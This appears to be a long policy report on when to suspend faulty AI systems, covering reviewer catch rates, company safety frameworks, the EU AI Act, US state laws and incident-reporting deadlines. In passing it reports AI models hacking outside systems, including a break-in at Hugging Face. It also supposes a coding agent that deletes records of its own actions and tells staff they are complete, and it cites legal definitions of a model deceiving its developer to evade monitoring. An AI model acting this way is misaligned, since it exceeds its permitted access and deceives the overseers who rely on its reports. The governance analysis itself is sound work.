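Regulators may have little data on how often people catch a fault. A former FAA engineer told The Columbian that, when analyzing a different fault, he needed the probability that pilots would respond wrongly. He asked several FAA pilots, got widely varying answers and settled on 1 in 100. If the true figure had been 1 in 10, the calculated risk would have been ten times higher. The National Academies found that the FAA's guidance called for comparing a single estimate with the agency's limits, without accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate.

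An AI deployer can test its reviewers instead of guessing, and until it has, it shouldn't put an optimistic catch rate into the formula.

### The case for suspending by default

One response to this uncertainty is to stop the system after a critical finding and make the operator prove that the system can run safely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar position on frontier models, favouring an "affirmative safety" regime in which developers must show with evidence that a model is safe, so that others don't discover its failures afterwards.

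Some government rules already use this default. Memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office, gives federal agencies 365 days to document safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that decide who gets benefits. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* (Public.Law) requires a government agency to stop using an automated decision tool, and any information it produced, if an impact assessment finds biased outcomes.

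The best argument for this default is that it gives the operator, which has the logs, staff and access needed to measure p and c, a reason to test its reviewers promptly. If doubt counted in favour of running the system, the operator would gain by leaving p and c unmeasured. The operator can also lift a mistaken suspension once better evidence arrives, whereas some of the harm from mistakenly keeping the system running will be permanent.

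Suspension can also do lasting damage. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how a federal court blocked this "blanket moratorium", faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order with much the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the spill itself presumably also discouraged drilling.

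A default that ignores the size of a fault can also discourage people from looking for faults. Under New York's wording, an agency must stop using a tool if it finds even a slight bias, but can keep using it if its assessment is too superficial to find any. OMB's memorandum also keeps the burden of proof on the agency, but is more flexible. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by explaining in writing why compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

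The precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm, doesn't settle whether to suspend a system either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes a weaker interpretation, in which the principle justifies restrictions but does not require them. That interpretation seems better for a benefits agency, because suspension could also cause serious harm by leaving thousands of people waiting for money.

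### The case for the narrowest measure

The opposing view is that an organisation should choose the smallest restriction that removes the risk. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, proposes a ladder of remedies for frontier models:

- A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and monitoring.
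- Moderate help with misuse could mean narrower access and more detailed logs.
- A high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass would lead to temporary restrictions and controlled access.
- An acute national security threat would trigger an emergency order and a classified review.

Rasser wrote after the US government's order against Fable 5, which Anthropic had opposed on similar grounds. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching, so a vulnerability alone is not a national security crisis. If every critical finding led to a full shutdown, popular models might rarely be available.

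A narrow suspension often costs less than closer oversight of the whole system. If the benefits agency suspends its system only for the 500 claimants with irregular wages, and the cost is proportional to the number of claims, suspension costs €3,500 a day. The 50 errors among everyone else cost another €25,000. The total, €28,500, is about half the cost of reviewing every claim and catching 60 per cent of the errors, and the agency needs no extra reviewers.

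An AI agent's tasks can be divided similarly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough when they are irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk. Its examples include sending emails to outsiders, making payments and changing live databases. A person could approve those actions before they are taken, while the agent continues with tasks that don't depend on them.

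Narrow measures fail if the operator has misunderstood the fault. The instructions to MAX pilots, for example, rested on a mistaken belief about what crews could do. The agency's €28,500 figure similarly depends on irregular wages being the real pattern. If the auditor found that pattern in only eight wrong decisions, it might be a coincidence.

Proportionality also leaves open who has to prove that a measure is sufficient. Rasser would put the burden on the government. A credible, acute threat would lead to a 72-hour review and then a temporary order, and the government would need independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. This protects companies from indefinite restrictions based on weak evidence, but a dangerous model could return to use because an understaffed agency was late.

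The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill, also calls for proportionate, graduated measures but has the opposite default. A company's petition against an emergency order would not pause the order, and the petition would count as refused if officials did not answer within five days. The company would therefore bear the harm if the government did not act.

An organisation can therefore combine the more convincing part of each position by first suspending every part of the system that the fault could plausibly affect, then narrowing the suspension whenever the operator shows that some part is safe. The operator should keep that burden of proof where the harm could be severe or irreversible. For small, correctable errors, such as the £4 parking overcharges, an automatic suspension would do more harm than the fault.

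### Suspending first and restoring under oversight

A practical rule is therefore to suspend the affected function, use the pause to find out whether oversight works, and restore the function under oversight if it does.

Suppose the benefits agency has never tested its reviewers and thinks catch rates of 30 and 60 per cent are equally likely. Oversight would cost €85,000 a day at the lower rate and €55,000 at the higher, an average of €70,000. Suspension also costs €70,000 a day, so the agency loses nothing on average by suspending the system while it tests the reviewers on old claims. If they catch 60 per cent, it can restore the system under oversight and save €15,000 a day. If they catch 30 per cent, suspension has already saved it €15,000 a day compared with oversight.

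The test has to include enough planted errors to show whether reviewers catch more than the break-even figure of 45 per cent. If they catch 22 of 36, or 61 per cent, their true rate could still be as low as 45 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, it could be as low as about 50 per cent.

Aviation also has a precedent for suspending first. Perez points out that the FAA set no return date when it grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 and later the 737 MAX. Airlines could fly the planes again only after making the required repairs. For the MAX, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew reacted. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly, and pilots had to complete new training. For faults that can kill, finishing the repair first is a better standard than restoring the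 system early under oversight.

Suspending first is a poor rule when stopping is itself dangerous. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where closing a valve in the middle of a reaction can cause the release the operator wants to prevent. An AI system that helps control such a plant may have to keep running under close watch until operators can shut it down in the right order. The rule also works badly if no fallback exists and even a two-day gap would cause serious harm.

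### Oversight that expires

An organisation that keeps a faulty system running under oversight can set a date on which suspension becomes automatic. This protects the people whom the fault might harm, because the operator cannot keep the system running indefinitely by saying that the repair is nearly ready. Many other time limits protect the operator instead. Perez notes, for example, that under America's Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue certain emergency orders for up to 60 days.

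The time limit for a repair should depend on how much total harm is acceptable, because engineers' estimates of repair times are often too optimistic. The FAA's guidelines take roughly this approach. According to the National Academies, the maximum acceptable risk across a fleet while airlines carry out a repair is three expected deaths, and the FAA calculates how long it would take to reach that total. A fault expected to cause a quarter of a death each month would reach it in a year.

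The MAX projection of 2,921 deaths over 35 years averages about 83 a year. At that rate, the fleet would have reached the limit in about two weeks, though it would have taken longer in 2018, when the fleet was much smaller. Outsiders can't tell how the FAA applied the limit, because the agency declined to discuss the analysis with the National Academies' committee.

The benefits agency could set a limit of 2,400 uncorrected wrong decisions. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong decisions, they miss 80 a day and the agency reaches the limit in 30 days. If they catch 30 per cent, they miss 140 a day and the agency reaches it in 17 days. Better oversight gives the engineers more time, and each new test of the reviewers can change the date when the agency expects to reach the limit. The limit should also take account of wrong decisions from before the audit, since a claimant who has already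 waited ten weeks may not be able to wait another four.

Automatic suspension has its own risks. Engineers may rush out an untested repair to beat the deadline, so an unproven repair should not prevent the suspension. The agency may also reach day 30 without enough caseworkers to replace the system. It should start training them on day one, even if it expects the repair to be ready in time, because otherwise the threat of suspension isn't credible and managers will extend the deadline.

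Some extensions will be reasonable, for example if the repair has passed most of its tests and suspension would delay payments just before a holiday. Someone outside the team that runs the system should decide whether to grant one, after seeing a new test of the reviewers and a new estimate of the remaining harm. Engineers can program the system to stop issuing refusals on day 31 unless that person signs an extension, so that it doesn't keep issuing them because someone forgot the date.

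## Who can order a suspension, and when does the law require one?

A deadline for automatic suspension does little good if the only person who can enforce it is the manager whose service would stop. The people who could suspend a system fastest work for its provider or deployer, but company policies are often unclear about which of them may do it. Governments can also intervene, though the main European duties don't apply yet and the United States has no federal law written for this purpose.

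### Who decides inside the AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks from their models. All three frameworks are much clearer about who may release a model than about who may suspend one already in use.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decisions about developing and deploying models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a decision only if it depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other models already allow. The policy has no procedure for withdrawing a model already in use and no rule for resolving disagreements between the chief executive and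 the officer. This version took effect on 8 July, and the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as the latest.

An employee who discovered the disconnected filter at a company with this policy could report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. The company would have to investigate promptly, and to notify the board promptly if the report proved correct and involved a material safety risk. The report would therefore reach people with the power to act, but the policy gives nobody an express right to close the overnight service during the investigation.

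According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy itself that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

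The commitments that replaced the pledge depend on what competitors do. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety measures, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic would then "strongly consider" pausing. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not require it to do so.

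The argument about competitors is reasonable for a long pause in development but much weaker for suspending a running system because of a fault. A provider that closes its overnight service for three weeks does not fall far behind in research, and customers who switch to a rival are worse off only if the rival's filter is broken too.

Anthropic's leaders can pause the release of its models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause does not affect models already in use.

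At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. An appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, and allows the board to reverse it. OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, but this power too covers only models that have not yet been released.

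OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers models already in use in more detail. It describes monitoring after launch, an incident response plan, and teams that investigate incidents and contain them if necessary. But it does not name anyone who may suspend a model. It also does not specify whether an audit finding would trigger the incident response plan if nobody has yet been harmed, as with the disconnected filter.

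These arrangements may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's wider tightening of safeguards to its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. On 1 September it was still using the old framework, under which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical. Like Anthropic's pause, these measures held back future models. The rewrite would be a good opportunity to name the person who can stop a current model.

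Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version published in September 2025, relies on corporate governance bodies instead of a named executive. These bodies must accept the safety case for a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels before the model's general release. A committee may well judge a safety case better than one person would, but it is harder to convene at short notice.

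All three companies may have much more specific internal instructions. An auditor should ask to see them, especially the list of people on call who can restrict a model without asking anyone else.

### When the person who decides also answers for revenue

A chief executive who orders a suspension has to explain the lost sales to investors, and the sums are now very large. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock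 market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which at least acknowledges the conflict between safety and investor pressure.

Other evidence about how companies handle it is harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

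The conflict matters even when the executive is honest. Leaving the disconnected filter unrepaired cost the public an expected £9,500 a day. If closing the overnight service would cost the provider £5,000 a day, closing it is clearly right. But the provider's accounts would show only that loss, not the attacks prevented.

Anthropic's policy addresses this problem for the people who review its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must not have close personal relationships with its staff either. The policy sets no similar rule for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, although they decide whether to accept the risk and the reviewers only comment on it. A chief executive with no financial interest in the company would be hard to find, which is a reason to give some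 of the power to somebody else.

Giving all of this power to a safety officer would create the opposite bias. An officer whom colleagues blame for every accident but never for an outage will stop systems too readily, and customers such as hospitals could suffer. Separating the power to stop from the power to restart avoids much of this. A safety officer could suspend any function for up to 72 hours without anyone's permission. To extend the suspension, the officer would have to persuade a board committee with no executives on it within that time. A mistaken suspension of the overnight service would then cost at most £15,000.

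Deployers need a similar arrangement, even if they are public bodies that sell nothing. The benefits office spends less when its system refuses valid claims, and the head of claims may have a waiting-time target that the office would miss during a suspension. Neither the finance director nor the head of claims should be able to veto a suspension alone.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised the American government more independent checks. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

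- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company remedies the problems it identifies.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company remedies identified problems.

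As Mascellino describes it, the accord does not mention suspension, so a company could keep a faulty model running unchanged for months and still claim to be remedying the problem. The board committee is still useful because its members do not run the business and would hear from the auditors directly, so they could decide whether a suspension should continue. But the accord requires them to ensure repairs and does not specify what they may do if the executives are slow.

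The accord also creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to Basu it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei described it to reporters as "a start", while the president's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in it and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the question is fair.

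On 3 December the White House set dates for putting the accord into practice. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord doesn't require these standards to cover suspension, but they could require each company to specify who may suspend a model, how quickly that person must be reachable, and who may restart it.

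### What EU law will require for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is more specific. It gives separate roles to the provider, the deployer and national authorities, and two of its rules apply directly to the benefits office and its software supplier.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 20*). It must also inform its deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem.

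Under the Act, withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it includes taking it out of service or disabling it, as well as getting it back from deployers, according to the text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the software company runs the screening system on its own servers, it could recall the system from every office by switching off access.

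Article 20 leaves the provider a lot of choice because any failure to conform triggers it, from an incomplete technical document to 180 wrongful refusals a week, and recalling a system over paperwork would make no sense. But the wording also allows a provider whose system has a dangerous fault to start a correction and argue that nothing more was appropriate. Closer oversight during the repair seems compatible with Article 20 if the provider can later defend that choice to an authority.

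The deployer has less choice, because Article 26(5) doesn't list closer oversight as an alternative to suspension. A deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also notify the provider or distributor and the authority.

Oversight can still affect whether the duty arises. The Act relies here on EU product law, under which a product presents a risk only if the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A benefits office could argue that its reviewers keep the danger below that level. An authority might accept this if the reviewers had caught 34 of the 36 planted refusals, but the office would have little evidence for its argument if they had caught only 5 or had never been tested.

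The law also leaves unclear how much the deployer must suspend. The article refers to the use of "that system", which, read literally, covers the office's automatic approvals as well as its refusals. Suspending both would make the backlog grow three times as fast. A sensible authority would probably accept suspending only the refusals, since approving valid claims endangers nobody. No court has ruled on this because the duty does not apply yet.

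National authorities can act if the companies do not. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If it finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, which can be at most 15 working days away. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. The benefits office would wrongly refuse about 540 more people during the three weeks allowed by the maximum deadline, so an authority should set a shorter one when people are already losing money.

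### When the European rules apply

The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The *Article 20* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates for that article. Article 26 is in the same section of the Act and follows the same timetable.

| Rule | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
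| Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Must suspend its use | Same dates as Article 20 |
| Article 73 | Mainly the provider | Must report serious incidents | Published guides conflict |
| Article 79 | National authority | Must order correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | European Commission | May request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |
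| Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | Providers that signed the Code | Must restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary | When the provider signed |

The confusion over when Article 73 applies probably arises because its chapter began to apply in August 2026, but the article covers providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later. A provider that has to choose a date before the Commission settles the matter would be safer assuming the earlier one.

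Article 79 is also of limited use until December 2027. Authorities already have the power, but they cannot find that a benefits system breaks high-risk requirements that don't yet apply to it. Until then, they can mainly use it against practices that the Act bans and against breaches of the transparency rules. Older systems may have even longer to comply, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave high-risk systems already used by public authorities until August 2030, unless someone significantly changed their design.

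A European benefits office that received a critical finding today would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to suspend its system. It would still have duties under other laws. Data protection authorities can temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data, which makes up nearly all of claims screening. Italy's authority used its powers against OpenAI at the end of March 2023. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The case suggests that a regulator can suspend a popular system quickly without an AI law, but only for faults that also breach data protection law.

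### General-purpose models in Europe

European rules already apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice covers models in use as well as unreleased ones. A signatory that discovered the disconnected filter would have to restrict or withdraw the affected service if the risk had become unacceptable, even if no attack had occurred.

However, the signatory decides for itself whether the risk is unacceptable, and its framework may not specify who makes that decision. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its European framework, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high but describes no matching procedure for withdrawal or recall. If something seriously undermines the company's reasons for accepting a model's risks, the framework provides for a new assessment and, where appropriate, an updated report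 to the authorities. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes, but the framework doesn't state whether they could take a model off the European market against the parent company's wishes.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, whether or not the provider signed the Code. It can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, that is up to $1.5 billion. But this process is slow compared with how quickly a model can do harm, which may be overnight, and Commission officials depend largely on the provider for information.

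### What American states can do

Three American states have passed laws about the developers of frontier models, but none of the laws appears to give an official the power to suspend a model. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The laws mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule.

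The laws can still support a suspension indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its framework under that law, so the state's attorney general could sue if the company broke its promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promised to suspend a model within 24 hours of a critical finding would risk a fine if it missed the deadline, and a competitor with a vaguer framework would avoid that risk.

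The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same figure for a first violation in New York. Both laws apply their main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these companies, so a company that compared only costs would often pay it and keep the model running.

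### Federal powers and export controls

No federal law gives a general power to suspend a faulty AI system, but some agencies can act against particular uses. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company for five years from using the technology for surveillance. Rite Aid had already stopped using it in 2020, so such an order can come years after a system is out of use. Federal agencies that use AI must follow stricter White House rules on high-impact systems.

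For frontier models, the government has turned to export controls, which it used in the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. These rules let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain software or technology to foreigners. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A model provider often cannot tell which of its users are foreign nationals, so a restriction aimed at foreigners may force it to suspend the model for everyone.

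The main advantage of this power is speed, which would matter if a model were about to help someone carry out an attack. But Congress designed export controls to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, not to get faults repaired, and they include no test for whether a safeguard is good enough to let the model return. The law also exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a company with good evidence that the government has misjudged a finding has few ways to challenge the decision. And export controls do nothing about a fault like the benefits office's, which harms people at home.

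### The court test in Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic has been trying to persuade Congress to pass a more predictable law. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

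The advocates have a good case on the court test, mainly because it requires proof that a catastrophe is "imminent". The disconnected filter was a critical finding because an attack could kill 100,000 people, not because one was close. To prove that one was imminent, a government lawyer would need evidence that somebody was already planning it, and with the monitoring gone as well, there would be nowhere to look for that evidence. So the test would fail for the broken safeguards that are hardest to detect in any other way.

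Requiring a court's approval is easier to defend. A judge could have asked why the government wanted to stop Fable 5 when, in Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Approval need not take long, since American courts can grant temporary orders within hours in an emergency. Congress could require court approval but lower the standard of proof, letting a judge suspend the affected function for a few days on credible evidence that a safeguard against catastrophic harm had failed. The government would then have to prove more to extend the order, and the company could end it by showing that its repair worked.

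Amodei (2026) has since suggested broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to employees'. Embedded evaluators would help with any court test, because they could notice within days that a filter had been disconnected and testify about it. They would be more useful if the law let them take such evidence directly to the officials who could ask for an order, without needing the company's permission.

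## Who must be told of the finding, and how quickly?

Most reporting laws don't require a company to tell officials about a fault until it has hurt somebody. A critical finding can therefore start no legal deadline, as happened when an update disconnected the filter from an AI provider's overnight service.

### The deadlines

Europe has two main sets of reporting deadlines. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems such as the benefits office's. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, if their providers signed the code. In the United States, three state laws set deadlines: California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They cover frontier models, meaning general models trained with more than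 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider becomes aware of a serious incident | National market surveillance authority | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely; at most 15 days |
| | The incident involves a death | Same | At most 10 days |
| | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | Same | At most 2 days |
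| AI Act, Article 20(2) | Provider becomes aware that its high-risk system presents a risk | Same | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk | Provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay |
| | Deployer identifies a serious incident | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Code, Commitment 9 | Provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
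| | In a serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days |
| | In a death | Same | 10 days |
| | In serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Same | 15 days |
| | After the first report | Same | Updates at least every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
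| New York, RAISE Act | Developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| All three states | Developer discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
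| Illinois, SB 315 (audits) | Developer receives its annual audit report | The public, the agency and the attorney general | 30 days |

The 15 days in Article 73 are a maximum. A provider that establishes on day three that its system probably caused the incident must report then. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

The AI Act itself doesn't set a deadline in days for providers of general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The fixed deadlines come from the Code, so a provider that didn't sign it has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

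### Why a critical finding may start no clock

The three state laws use nearly the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which for California appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
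- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The disconnected filter does not fit any of these descriptions. It raises the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California does not require a company to report even a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The law instead protects certain employees who report such a danger. It does not protect outside evaluators, who found the fault in this case.

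The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death, and three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already occurred. A developer that sees a customer preparing an attack may therefore have no duty under these laws to call the police. Most companies would surely call anyway, but the states could easily extend the rule to any imminent danger.

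Unlike other incidents, deception can count as one before anyone suffers harm. Suppose an auditor reads the logs of a coding agent in ordinary use and finds that it deleted records of its own actions, then told staff the records were complete. That could start the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and Illinois. The same behaviour would not count in a test designed to elicit deception, which makes sense, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. Even in ordinary use, the developer also has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it has an interest in deciding that it does not.

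European law also defines a serious incident by its results. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the European Commission's draft guidance, which lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, caused by a person acting on the system's output. Violations of fundamental rights count only if they are serious and affect many people. One example is a hiring system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

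Under that guidance, the benefits office's finding is probably reportable, because the system has already refused valid claims, about 180 people a week are affected, and most of them may belong to one group. The provider could argue that a mistaken refusal is an administrative error, not a breach of fundamental rights law. That argument would be weaker if the errors mainly affected migrants or disabled people, for example. The city's £4 overcharges for parking permits would almost certainly not count unless they were discriminatory.

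### European duties that don't depend on harm

Article 20(2) of the AI Act is the most important exception for high-risk systems. A provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authority, even if the system has not harmed anyone. Article 26(5) gives the deployer a parallel duty, along with its duty to suspend. Neither duty applies before December 2027. Once they do, an auditor's finding alone could require notice, whether or not an incident has occurred.

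The Code has a slower equivalent for general-purpose models. Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable. If they have reason to believe something has materially undermined this explanation, they must update the report, then send the new version within five business days of confirming it. The disconnected filter would qualify, because the explanation presumably relied on it. But the Code requires only that signatories complete the update within a "reasonable" time, so several weeks could pass before the AI Office learned of the fault.

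The American states have a weaker substitute. They forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, with an exception for statements made in good faith. A provider that learned in January that its filter was disconnected could not tell customers in February that the filter checks every request, but it could comply by saying nothing about the filter.

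### When a company becomes aware

The AI Act does not define "becomes aware", although most of its reporting deadlines depend on that term. European data protection authorities settled the same question for data breaches, which organisations must normally report within 72 hours of becoming aware. Under their guidance, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and it may investigate briefly first. An AI authority might well adopt the same reading.

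On that reading, an anonymous complaint that the benefits system "refuses everyone" would give the provider a reason to check, but would not make it aware of an incident. The audit, however, has already identified 36 wrongful refusals, so the provider would find it hard to claim that it was still uncertain a week after receiving the results. It can be aware of an incident without knowing the cause or the exact error rate.

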